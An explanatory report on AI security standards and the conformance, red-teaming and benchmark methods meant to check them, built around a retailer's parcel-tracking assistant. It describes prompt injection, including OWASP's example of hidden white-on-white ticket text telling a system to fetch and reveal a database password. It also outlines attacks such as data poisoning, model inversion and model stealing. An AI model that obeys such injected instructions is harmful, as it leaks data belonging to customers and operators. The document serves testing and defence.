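# AI security standards and the red teaming and testing methods that check them

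## What a security standard says and what a test adds

A security standard for an AI system is a published document that sets out which assets need protection and who must protect them. The bodies that write these standards include ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which publish jointly on information technology; ETSI, a European standards institute with roots in telecommunications; NIST, the US government's standards agency; and OWASP, a volunteer community that began in web application security. The procedure for checking whether a system meets a standard is usually in a separate document, often written by a different body.

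A standard is not binding on its own. ISO/IEC (2021) state in the drafting rules for their committees that any obligation comes from outside, such as from a law or contract that refers to the standard. Conformity assessment begins once someone must comply, or wants to claim that they do. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, uses the international definition of conformity assessment, a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification.

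A single requirement can show how a standard and a test work together. Suppose an online retailer puts an AI assistant on its website to tell customers where their parcels are. The assistant is a language model with access to the order database, and the retailer does not want it to give one customer's records to another.

### The written requirement

A standards committee might write, "The assistant shall not disclose customer records to anyone who lacks permission to see them." Under the ISO/IEC rules, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. If the sentence used "should", a retailer whose assistant leaks records could still claim conformance. ETSI, which has a baseline for AI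 systems and a separate conformance document for it, calls a requirement a "provision". ISO and IEC use that word for recommendations and instructions as well.

Anyone who claims conformance to a standard must follow its normative text. Informative text, such as background and worked examples, only helps the reader, so a tester can skip a procedure in an informative annex without affecting the conformance claim.

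The same concern about customer records can lead to a requirement on either a process or an outcome. "The developer shall test the assistant for disclosure of customer records before release" is a process requirement. A dated test report satisfies it as worded, even if the report records three leaks. "The assistant shall withstand attempts to extract another customer's records" is an outcome requirement, and an assistant that leaks those records fails it regardless of the documentation.

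ISO/IEC prefer that committees writing standards specify outcomes wherever possible. For example, a standard for tables should state how stable and strong a table must be, rather than require four wooden legs. Committees should usually leave out the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the finished product, although the rules allow exceptions for goods such as pressure vessels. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that outcome requirements can lead to complicated and costly testing.

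Software has often been one of the exceptions. According to CEN-CENELEC, assessors of medical-device software under the former EU directives expected to examine the manufacturer's full quality system because nobody can test software exhaustively. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to an assistant that accepts any sentence a customer types.

Outcome requirements are easy to write but hard to verify. The ISO/IEC rules forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and "withstand attempts" is not much better, because it leaves open whose attempts and how many. The rules also bar claims about a product's reliability when no known test could verify them in a reasonably short time, and "shall not disclose", read literally, is a claim about every conversation the assistant will ever have.

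The missing limits come from a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. For the retailer, the attacker might be a customer with an ordinary account, no inside knowledge and one evening to spare, who wants a neighbour's address.

### The control

The requirement can be met in different ways, and the developer usually chooses how. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard put in place to meet a requirement. The developer could use the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to forbid it to reveal other people's data. The developer could also add a filter that scans each answer for addresses and phone numbers, or restrict the database search to the signed-in customer's records. The operator, here the retailer, then has to keep the control working by setting permissions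 correctly and watching the logs.

These controls differ greatly in strength. OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of the community's open guide to AI security, warns that nothing enforces a system-prompt control against prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads, to make the system act against the wishes of its operator or user. It is indirect when the text comes from a document, web page or tool. In OWASP's example, an attacker files a support ticket with white-on-white text telling the system to fetch the main database password and include it in the reply. A restricted search is more reliable because the model never receives the neighbour's record, so no wording can extract it unless the record was also in the training data.

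### Four ways of checking

A tester may work for the developer, the customer or an independent laboratory. The tester needs a testing method, a written procedure that specifies what to examine, what to try and how to judge the result. If a method is likely to suit two or more types of product, ISO/IEC require committees to put it in a separate document.

The easiest check is document inspection, in which the tester reads the design, the access rules and the records of earlier tests. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from the Spanish AI agency, explains that under one of the procedures in the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements. Inspection can establish that somebody chose an access rule and tested it before release, so it suits process requirements, but it cannot establish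 that the running system follows the design.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. For the retailer, it might consist of 500 known injection prompts and a program that searches every answer for customer data. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a defined harmful outcome. Five leaks in 500 attempts would be a rate of 1%. Benchmarks are good for comparison because anyone can rerun the same set on the next version or on a competitor's product.

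However, the score is only as reliable as the detector. For example, OWASP pair the request "Can you give me the phone number of John" with a search for any series of digits. This rule would flag a harmless order number and miss a phone number spelled out in words. A fixed list of attacks also goes out of date. OWASP note that tools that search for inputs to mislead a model often rely on published attacks and will not necessarily protect against new ones.

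In a penetration test, a tester is authorised to try to break into a system within an agreed scope. The tester can bypass the model and, as OWASP recommend, query the search index directly with different users' credentials, then compare the results with what each user may see. An index that returns a record the user may not see fails, even if the model leaves that record out of its answer, because the data has already crossed the access boundary. The tester might also start with read access to the stored index, as a thief with a database password would, and try to reconstruct customer records from its numerical vectors. A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out routes the team couldn't find within its scope and time.

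Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers and search for failures that are not on any fixed list. A red team would try to obtain the neighbour's address over many conversations, changing tactics as it went. An attack that the team designs or adjusts to beat a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Persistence matters because, as OWASP warn, constraints that hold on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth. Of the four ways of checking, red teaming has the best chance of finding a weakness nobody had thought of, but its results are the hardest to compare across systems because they depend on who was on the team and how long they worked. A red-team exercise that finds nothing does not show that the system has no weaknesses.

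People use these labels loosely. OWASP uses "pentesting" for conventional software testing at the start of its guide, but later describes penetration tests of AI agents that include prompt injection. A buyer who reads that a product "passed red teaming" learns very little without knowing the scope, the threat model and the number of attempts.

### The verdict, and the Common Criteria precedent

Somebody then has to turn the findings into a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has detailed rules for this step. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 text of its evaluation method, which defines four roles. The sponsor commissions the evaluation, and the developer makes the product and supplies evidence about it. The evaluator carries out the evaluation and assigns the verdicts, while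 an evaluation authority monitors the evaluator and issues the certificate. A different entity must fill each role to prevent undue influence, except that the developer may also be the sponsor.

Every verdict starts as inconclusive and becomes a pass only when the evaluator has completed the work and found the requirement met. A single fail makes the overall verdict a fail. The method also uses "check" for verdicts reached by simple comparison, which takes no expertise, and "examine" for those reached by expert analysis. For example, an evaluator would check that the retailer's test report exists and examine the quality of the attacks in it.

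OWASP's rule is less strict. A system fails its prompt injection test if the harm is unacceptably severe given the likelihood of the attack. The system can still pass when an attack succeeds but triggers an alert, provided that the response limits the damage enough. The retailer's assistant could therefore pass under one method and fail under the other for the same leak, so a requirement that names no testing method doesn't settle the result.

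Common Criteria is also the usual precedent for keeping requirements and method in separate documents. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the security requirements and ISO/IEC 18045 contains the evaluation method. New editions of both appeared in May 2026. The first part of 15408, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), places the method outside its scope and refers the reader to 18045. It also includes a warning to purchasers that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties evaluated and the methods used. The new 18045 (ISO/IEC, 2026), published under the same main title, is primarily for evaluators and certifiers. It covers independent testing and five levels of vulnerability analysis, among other topics. Its annex on vulnerability assessment was informative in the 2022 Common Criteria text but is now normative, so evaluators who claim conformance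 must follow it.

Assessors also have standards to meet. CEN-CENELEC groups standards into levels, with separate ones for the product or organisation being assessed, the assessment procedure, and the body that carries it out. A laboratory that runs a test badly therefore fails a different standard from the one the retailer fails if its assistant leaks information.

### Why AI systems strain the arrangement

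Part 4 of ISO/IEC 15408 (2026) asks for evaluation methods that are "objective, repeatable and reproducible", but a language model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. OWASP therefore tells testers to run each test several times and, for AI agents, to report rates instead of a single pass or fail. Repeated runs can still miss a low success rate. If an attack works in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is about an 82% chance (0.99^20) that twenty runs will all come back clean. It takes roughly 300 clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. An attacker who makes 300 attempts against a true rate of 1% has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures apply to only one wording of one attack. Because the inputs are open-ended language, an attacker can also rephrase the request, translate it, encode it or spread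 it over a long conversation, and no test set covers every variation.

The other difficulty is that AI systems change after release. A Common Criteria evaluator works from stable, formally issued versions of the evidence. The retailer's assistant has no fixed version, because the supplier may replace the underlying model, the retailer may rewrite the system prompt, and new documents may enter the search index every day. OWASP asks testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to rerun the test regularly. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. AESIA describes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so the system's behaviour can change within those limits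 without a new assessment.

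## ETSI's baseline for AI systems and its separate conformance document

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European Standard EN 304 223, sets out who must do what to keep an AI system secure, from design to the deletion of the model. The procedure for checking compliance belongs in a separate conformance document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, so a company could claim conformance to the baseline before there was an agreed way to test the claim.

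ETSI's baseline grew out of a voluntary code of practice from the UK government. ETSI first issued it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, then put a new version to a vote of national standards bodies as a European Standard between September and December. A European Standard displaces national ones, so the national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards. The baseline covers AI systems that contain deep neural networks, including generative AI. ETSI did not write it for academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them.

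### Thirteen principles in five phases

The 13 principles of the April 2025 specification expand into 72 items that a firm can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The European Standard also has 72 numbered provisions. The breakdown below groups these provisions by lifecycle phase and by whether they contain a requirement ("shall") or only a recommendation ("should").

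| Phase | Principles | With a "shall" | Only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, design for security, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with end-users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
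| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement. Only the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring have more recommendations than requirements, while all six provisions on the supply chain are requirements. These counts are a crude measure, since one demanding requirement can take a firm more work than ten easy ones, but they do show that firms have the most freedom in how they test and monitor their systems.

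### How duties pass from developer to operator

ETSI divides the people around an AI system into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators, including contractors working for someone else, deploy it in their infrastructure or maintain it. Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data the system needs. End-users are the employees and consumers who use it. Affected entities are people and technologies, such as apps, that may never interact with the system. The printed definition describes them as "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions, which may be a drafting error because it contradicts the group's name.

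Suppose the retailer from the previous section hires an agency to build its parcel assistant, and the agency uses a language model from an AI company. The retailer is the System Operator. The AI company and the agency are both Developers, because one created the model and the other adapted it into a system. ETSI has no table that divides the duties between two Developers. Its closest guidance is in its supplier rules, under which a firm that works with an external provider must carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard.

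The handover between Developer and System Operator is clearer. If the agency identifies a threat it can't resolve, it must tell the retailer, and the retailer must tell its customers. The agency must provide security updates where possible, and the retailer must deliver them. If the agency is an outside firm, it must also give the retailer the information needed to explain to customers how the system uses and stores their data.

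ETSI requires developers to document the system's design and their plans for maintaining it, but only recommends that they make the documentation available to operators. An operator such as a retailer would be wise to require access to it in the contract. Without the documentation, the retailer may have to meet another provision, which requires operators that use a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, carry out a risk assessment and have mitigating controls.

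ETSI classes a business that creates a model and deploys it in its own organisation as both Developer and System Operator. If the retailer wrote the assistant itself, it would have both sets of duties. The developer's warnings and the operator's questions would then pass between colleagues, so no outside party would question the retailer's work.

### What Principle 9 requires

The provisions on testing are mostly in Principle 9, which belongs to the development phase.

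Provision 5.2.5-1 requires Developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment process. ETSI does not specify the kind of test. The provision requires testing but not a particular result, so an agency that finds leaks and releases the assistant anyway can still meet it, though it may have broken other provisions.

Under provision 5.2.5-2, System Operators must test the system before they deploy it, with support from Developers. The operator's test can find problems that the developer's missed because it covers the actual installation, which for a retailer would include a live order database and real customer accounts. A firm with both roles must do both tests, but the wording doesn't prevent it from running one set of tests and counting it for both.

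Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends using independent security testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system. Because this is only a recommendation, the retailer can let the agency's own engineers do all the testing and still claim conformance. ETSI doesn't define "independent", so a firm might argue that a colleague from another department qualifies.

Provision 5.2.5-3 recommends that Developers share their findings with System Operators to inform the operators' own tests. Provision 5.2.5-4 recommends that Developers check that operators and end-users cannot use the model's outputs to reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data.

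Provision 5.2.5-4.1 recommends but does not require a similar evaluation for outputs that give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". This is the closest that Principle 9 comes to a test for prompt injection. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but no provision mentions it by name.

### Testing someone else's model, and testing again

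ETSI's provision 5.2.3-3, part of the supply-chain principle, is one of two provisions outside Principle 9 that affect how often a system is due for a test. It requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they plan to use. The agency and the retailer must therefore each repeat evaluations themselves rather than rely only on the AI company's published safety scores.

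This is one of the stronger testing duties in the standard, because someone who did not make the model does the checking. But the retailer can't re-run an evaluation without knowing what the original was, and ETSI only recommends that Developers share their findings. If the AI company publishes a score but not the test items, the retailer has to use its own test instead. ETSI doesn't say which evaluations to choose or what to do if the results differ.

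Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that, after release, Developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and therefore test its security again. ETSI does not define "major". Although this provision says only "should", 5.2.5-1 requires Developers to test every system before they release it. A new test is therefore mandatory if the Developer calls the update a new release, but a Developer that calls it maintenance can argue that the old test still counts.

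Changes do trigger other duties. Threat modelling and risk management must address any security risks that arise when a setting is introduced or updated. Operators must also tell end-users before updating a model. The retailer therefore has to announce a new model to its customers, while retesting by the Developer is only recommended.

### One provision that is easy to check and one that is not

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so a recipient can confirm that the file is the one the Developer released.

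A tester can check this provision in a few minutes by listing the components the Developer distributes, finding the published hash for each, downloading the file, computing its hash and comparing the two hashes. Two competent testers should get the same answer. In Common Criteria terms this is a "check", which takes no expert judgement.

The wording on hashes leaves some gaps. ETSI does not name an acceptable hash function or say where to publish the hash, and an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and its hash. If the AI company offers its model only over the internet, without distributing files, there may be nothing to hash. A matching hash also proves only that the file is authentic, so a model that was poisoned before its hash was computed would still pass the check.

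Provision 5.1.2-2 is much more ambitious. It makes Developers and System Operators responsible for building AI systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" and cope with unexpected inputs and system failures. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. The provision doesn't specify who the attacker is, how long they try, or how many successful attacks are acceptable.

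Suppose two laboratories test the parcel assistant. The first sends it 500 published injection prompts, sees no leak and reports a pass. The second spends a week adapting its attacks to the assistant's answers, obtains a neighbour's address and reports a fail. Both have applied the provision as written. It could be read strictly enough to fail any system that a patient attacker can trick even once, or loosely enough to pass any system whose design document describes some defences.

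The strict reading is hard to reconcile with provision 5.1.3-4, in which ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A tester could instead test against the attacker described in the threat analysis that Developers and System Operators must carry out under 5.1.3-1. That would make the test more definite, but a developer who imagined only weak attackers would pass more easily. Operators have similar freedom in choosing controls, since they may weigh the cost against their own "corporate risk tolerance".

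Many provisions fall between these extremes. For example, provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function requires. For the parcel assistant, a tester can read the database permissions, sign in as one customer and try to retrieve another customer's order. Somebody still has to decide which permissions the assistant needs, but they can settle that from the design.

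### The conformance document and the guide

TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)", should set out how to test provisions like these. ETSI describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard. But the standard has no normative references and lists TS 104 216 only among its informative ones, which ETSI says are "not required for conformance". A firm can therefore claim to conform without using TS 104 216, and a customer who wants the claim tested by that method has to ask for it, for example in a contract.

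It is unclear whether ETSI has published the conformance document yet. Moldova's standards institute publishes monthly lists of new ETSI publications, and the document is in neither standard.md's *ETSI Iunie 2026* (2026) nor its *ETSI iulie 2026* (2026). It could have appeared in the spring or since the end of July. Until its tests are in general use, each laboratory has to devise its own, and a pass from one may not mean the same as a pass from another.

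ETSI published its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128), a technical report, in May 2025, seven months before the European Standard, when the baseline was still a technical specification. ETSI refers readers of the baseline to the guide for information on the AI lifecycle, examples of implementation and guidance on different types of AI systems. The guidance on system types is useful for open-source models, because some of the duties on Developers fit them less well.

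The guide is for engineers, who can use examples to find controls that help a system "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The conformance document is for testers, who need a rule for deciding whether the chosen controls are good enough. A further report, TR 104 159, will apply the baseline to generative AI. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), it will concentrate on deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

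### The finished model: connected consumer devices

ETSI has already published separate requirements and tests for consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras and smart speakers. It published the requirements, EN 303 645, in June 2020 and the tests, TS 103 701, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), 14 months later. By that measure, the wait for the AI tests is not unusual.

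TS 103 701 is 135 pages long and defines test cases and assessment criteria for each provision in EN 303 645, so a supplier can have its compliance with recommendations assessed as well as its compliance with requirements. EN 303 645 also requires suppliers to record a justification for each recommendation they don't follow. The AI baseline has no such rule, so a retailer that decides against independent testers doesn't have to explain why.

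For example, the consumer-device tests check that any password a device uses outside its factory default state is unique to that device or chosen by the user. This requirement is meant to stop a manufacturer from shipping a million cameras with the same password, because anyone who learned it could log in to all of them.

The supplier of a camera first fills in two forms. In the implementation conformance statement, the supplier states which provisions the camera meets and which do not apply. In the second form, called "implementation extra information for testing", it gives the technical details the laboratory needs. For passwords, it lists every way to log in to the camera and explains how the factory generates any pre-installed passwords. Similar forms are common in telecommunications. For instance, standard.md lists a three-part set of ETSI conformance tests for a 5G interface: a conformance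 statement, a set of test purposes, and a test suite with its own extra information form.

The laboratory then assesses the declared design in a conceptual test. A supplier might declare, for example, that the factory derives each password from the camera's network address. The passwords would be unique, but a nearby attacker could read the address from the network and work out the password. A separate provision addresses this by requiring a generation mechanism that reduces the risk of automated attacks. Passwords that only change a counter, such as "password1" and "password2", would fail it too.

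The laboratory then runs a functional test on the camera itself. It sets the camera up as a customer would and checks whether it behaves as declared. It also looks for login methods that the supplier did not declare, for example by scanning the camera's network ports. This test would find an undeclared maintenance login with a shared password, even though the declared design looked sound.

The laboratory needs both tests. With only a few cameras to test, it can't check that a million passwords are different, so it has to assess the mechanism that generates them. But a description of the mechanism doesn't show that the factory used it. The verdict for each test case is pass, fail or inconclusive, and the laboratory can trace it to a particular declaration or observation.

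The same method would suit the AI provision on hashes well. The Developer would declare its components and their hashes, and the laboratory would assess the hash function and recompute the values. The method is harder to apply to resistance to attack. A laboratory can hope to find all of a camera's logins because their number is limited, but the parcel assistant accepts any text, so the laboratory can't tell from the declared defences when it has tried enough attacks. For that provision, TS 104 216 would have to add limits that the baseline leaves out.

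The consumer-device pair also shows that a voluntary baseline can become the basis for regulation. IDM reports that Australia's mandatory rules for smart devices, in force since 4 March 2026, are based on EN 303 645. ETSI has added requirements for particular products, and standard.md's *ETSI august 2026* (2026) includes new editions for smart door locks and voice-controlled devices. If governments or buyers start to rely on EN 304 223 in the same way, they will need tests that give consistent results.

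### From a single audit to continuous assessment

The parcel assistant could have a different model next month, while a camera's password system may stay the same for years. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, deals with such changes by replacing the occasional audit with automated measurements that repeat throughout the system's life. ETSI's committee on testing methods produced it, not the AI security committee behind EN 304 223, and a firm can use it to check requirements from any source.

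Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains that the process begins with scoping. The organisation gathers the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, customer obligations and its own policies, and combines them into one conformity specification. The retailer might include the ETSI provisions on permissions and on withstanding attacks, along with a promise in its privacy policy.

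The next step, operationalisation, turns those requirements into things that software can measure. The organisation chooses quality dimensions, such as privacy or cybersecurity, and identifies the risks under each. It then derives measurable requirements, with metrics and thresholds, and decides how to take the measurements. For the retailer, the dimension could be privacy, and the risk could be that the assistant reveals another customer's address. The metric might be the number of leaks in 500 test prompts each night, with a threshold of zero.

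After that, the assessment runs in cycles. Some are scheduled, and others follow an event such as a model update, data drift or a performance anomaly. In each cycle, the tools collect evidence from logs, test results, model parameters and data samples. An assessment engine compares the results with the thresholds and links each finding to the requirement it concerns. This gives the organisation an updated conformity status and a record of how it has changed. If the organisation fixes a problem, the next cycle measures whether the fix worked.

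The baseline, EN 304 223, only recommends a new security test after a major update. A retailer could make up for this by repeating its measurements after every model update, which would also avoid arguments about what counts as major.

Repetition also helps to find rare failures. Suppose each prompt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a leak. An auditor who visits once a year and runs 500 prompts once has about a 39% chance of finding at least one leak. Running the same prompts every night for a week raises that to about 97%, provided that the system doesn't change.

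ETSI describes three ways to use the results. In a self-assessment, the provider reviews them internally and records its own conformity status. In a third-party assessment, external auditors get access to the reports and evidence. The results can also be used for certification. ETSI defines separate roles for the organisation under audit, the auditor and the entity that attests conformity. Independence and objectivity are among the method's basic assumptions, but they are difficult to guarantee when a provider assesses itself.

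The method is also demanding to use, since ETSI's mandatory prerequisites include a comprehensive knowledge base, technical and operational expertise, and suitable infrastructure. A large AI company probably has all of these, but a retailer with one chatbot may have to rely on its supplier to measure the supplier's own product.

The biggest difficulty is choosing metrics and thresholds. TS 104 008 has an informative annex with two worked examples, including one about a support-ticket assistant leaking personal data. That example is close to the retailer's case, but it isn't binding. One firm could set its threshold at zero leaks in 500 difficult prompts and another at five leaks in 500 easy ones, and both could report that they conform. Someone comparing them would need to see each firm's operationalisation specification, which records these choices.

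Automated measurement, like any fixed list of attacks, can also miss new techniques. If an attacker finds a new way to extract addresses, the reported status will still show a pass until someone adds the technique to the test set or a detector recognises a real leak.

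## ISO's security guidance and its draft red-teaming specification

A fixed test set only catches the attacks it contains, so testers need a good list of attacks to draw on. ISO and IEC published such a list, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. It describes threats specific to AI systems and explains how to detect and mitigate them. A different committee is still developing ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a specification on red teaming.

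### What ISO/IEC 27090 covers

ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a summary on a consultancy's website, lists three main clauses. Clause 5 applies information security to AI, clause 6 describes the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and each other. These interactions matter because a mitigation for one attack can make another more rewarding. For example, if the retailer keeps full transcripts to detect attacks on its parcel assistant, attackers have another store of customer data to steal.

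The standard covers at least a dozen attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false material in the data a system learns from. In evasion, an attacker crafts inputs that mislead the finished system. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion tries to reconstruct that data. Model stealing targets the trained model. The list also includes prompt injection and output injection. In output injection, a system's answer carries harmful code into the software that receives it.

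The standard gives each attack about a page of advice, which describes the attack, then its possible consequences, then ways to detect and mitigate it. An engineer at the agency building the parcel assistant could use the page on prompt injection to choose controls. A page leaves little room for a test procedure, but the standard has an extensive list of references for readers who need more. Annex A maps the attacks to lifecycle stages and to the assets they threaten. The other annexes cover AI versions of conventional attacks and federated machine learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

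ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Suppose the retailer's staff misconfigure the database search, and the assistant shows a neighbour's address to a customer who asked an innocent question. The leak harms the neighbour as much as a deliberate attack would, but accidents like this aren't the main focus of 27090.

The list will also become outdated. The committee began work in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. According to ISO27001security's blog post *AI security standard 27090*, written shortly before the standard was published, ISO standards usually take three years or more to produce.

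### Why nobody can certify a system against it

ISO/IEC 27090 still only offers guidance, although its published title drops that word, which appeared in the draft title as "Guidance for addressing security threats". According to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090*, 2026), the document "aims to provide information to organizations". It sets no requirements, so an auditor has nothing to certify a system against. If a supplier advertises an assistant as "27090 certified", the buyer should ask what the certificate is for.

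A buyer can still use the guidance in a contract. The retailer could require the agency to consider every attack in 27090, test for those that apply and hand over the results. The retailer would also have to specify what counts as a pass.

ISO/IEC 42001, which 27090 draws on for its mitigation advice, does contain requirements, and certification bodies audit organisations against it. But it covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An auditor might ask whether the agency assesses the risks of its AI systems, acts on what it finds and reviews the results. The auditor doesn't have to attack those systems, for example by trying to extract a neighbour's address.

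The agency could therefore hold a valid 42001 certificate while its assistant leaks records. The certificate is still useful, because an organisation with a working management system is more likely to notice the leak and fix it. But it is evidence about the organisation, so a buyer who wants to know whether the assistant is secure also needs a test of the assistant.

### The testing series

ISO and IEC are developing the 42119 series to provide requirements and guidance on testing AI. The red-teaming part, TS 42119-7, will offer "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI systems. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* gives its planned contents:

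- definitions and terminology for red teaming in AI
- how to identify risks, objectives and attack vectors, and when red teaming applies
- methods for planning and carrying out an assessment
- procedures for documenting and reporting the findings
- recommendations for fitting red teaming into the AI system's lifecycle

ISS lists the project at stage 20.00, which means the committee has registered it in its work programme. It reached that stage on 15 April 2025. The German standards institute, DIN, still lists it as *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, where AWI stands for "approved work item", so a red team can't yet claim to have followed it.

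The planned methods will align "as appropriate" with ISO/IEC 29119, a series of software-testing standards published jointly with the engineering association IEEE. Part 2 describes test processes at three levels: the organisation's overall approach to testing, the management of a test project, and the design and running of tests. Part 3 sets out the documentation. For a red team attacking the parcel assistant, following these standards could mean agreeing a plan first, recording each attempt and reporting the results in a standard form. The team would not need to follow a script, because the 29119 processes also support unscripted testing.

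Part 2 of the AI series, an overview published in November 2025, is stricter about process. *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (iTeh Standards, 2025) states that AI testing and its documentation "shall" follow the 29119 test processes and documentation rules, respectively. These requirements govern how testing is carried out, so a laboratory can meet all of them and still report that the assistant leaks addresses.

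Part 2 also explains how to decide what to test. The tester identifies the risks, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, and combines the two into a level of exposure, which is used to rank the risks. The tester then chooses a treatment, which might be a review of the data, a particular kind of test, or no test at all if the organisation accepts or transfers the risk. For the retailer, a leaked address would probably rank above a wrong delivery date. But an organisation that underestimates the likelihood of an attack can follow these steps and still test very little.

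The third document, TS 42119-8, will cover systems that take text prompts and generate text, so it is the closest match for the parcel assistant. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, at the start of a committee meeting it hosted. The project began earlier, in September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. ISO lists the project at the same stage as the red-teaming part, with a working draft already prepared.

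Part 8 is meant to make assessments consistent, reproducible and comparable, and it will cover benchmarking as well as red teaming. But the proposers don't intend to set technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the page on the proposal from BSI, the British standards body. One laboratory could therefore stop after 20 attempts that find no problem and another after 300, and their reports might look alike even though the second laboratory has much stronger evidence.

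### Two committees, and a tester between them

The same joint ISO/IEC technical committee on information technology oversees all of this work, which is divided among its subcommittees. SC 27, on security, produced 27090. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft under that subcommittee's working group on security controls and services. A joint working group of SC 42, on AI, and SC 7, on software and systems engineering, is responsible for the red-teaming and text-system parts. The same two subcommittees prepared the overview.

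This division makes sense because security specialists know the attacks and software testers know how to plan and document a test. But it leaves the person testing the parcel assistant to connect the two. BSI's page lists more than a dozen related documents that part 8 should build on or coordinate with, and 27090 isn't among them.

The most obvious connection is through assets. Annex A of 27090 links each attack to the assets it threatens, while the overview in 42119-2 groups risks by area: development and operational processes, AI functions, the model, data, inputs and outputs. A tester can look up the asset in the first document, find the corresponding area in the second and choose a test. One possible matching for the parcel assistant looks like this:

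| Attack in 27090 | Area in 42119-2 | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data | Plant false records in a copy of the training data and see whether the quality checks catch them |
| Membership inference | Model | Compare the model's responses to records from its training data and to similar records it has never seen |
| Model stealing | Model | Try to copy the model files with an ordinary employee's access |
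| Prompt injection | Inputs | Red-team the whole assistant with a test order database connected |
| Output injection | Outputs | Check that the website doesn't run code contained in an answer |

The table also shows why the tester can't rely on part 8 alone. Its proposers limit red teaming to attacks made through prompts because, they reason, governments and companies mostly red-team that way today. This leaves out techniques such as data poisoning and model inversion, both of which 27090 covers. Even if they are right about current practice, an attacker who can alter the training data doesn't have to use prompts. To test for the attacks part 8 leaves out, the retailer would need the broader red-teaming part, once it exists, or a conventional penetration test.

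### Is red teaming too loosely defined to count as assurance?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that policymakers and companies expected more from red teaming than it could deliver. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times and described it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. The order did not specify which flaws to look for, who should take part, what resources they should have or what should happen to the findings.

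The researchers used public reports to examine six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference where participants attacked various models. Crowdworkers and event participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers described six or seven months of red teaming before release. Some participants with little time kept returning to a kind of harm that was easy to produce. A team with 40 minutes to attack the parcel assistant might likewise ask for a neighbour's address in 20 different ways and never think to hide an instruction in a document.

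All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three, and none of the reports gave the full cost. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the red team found.

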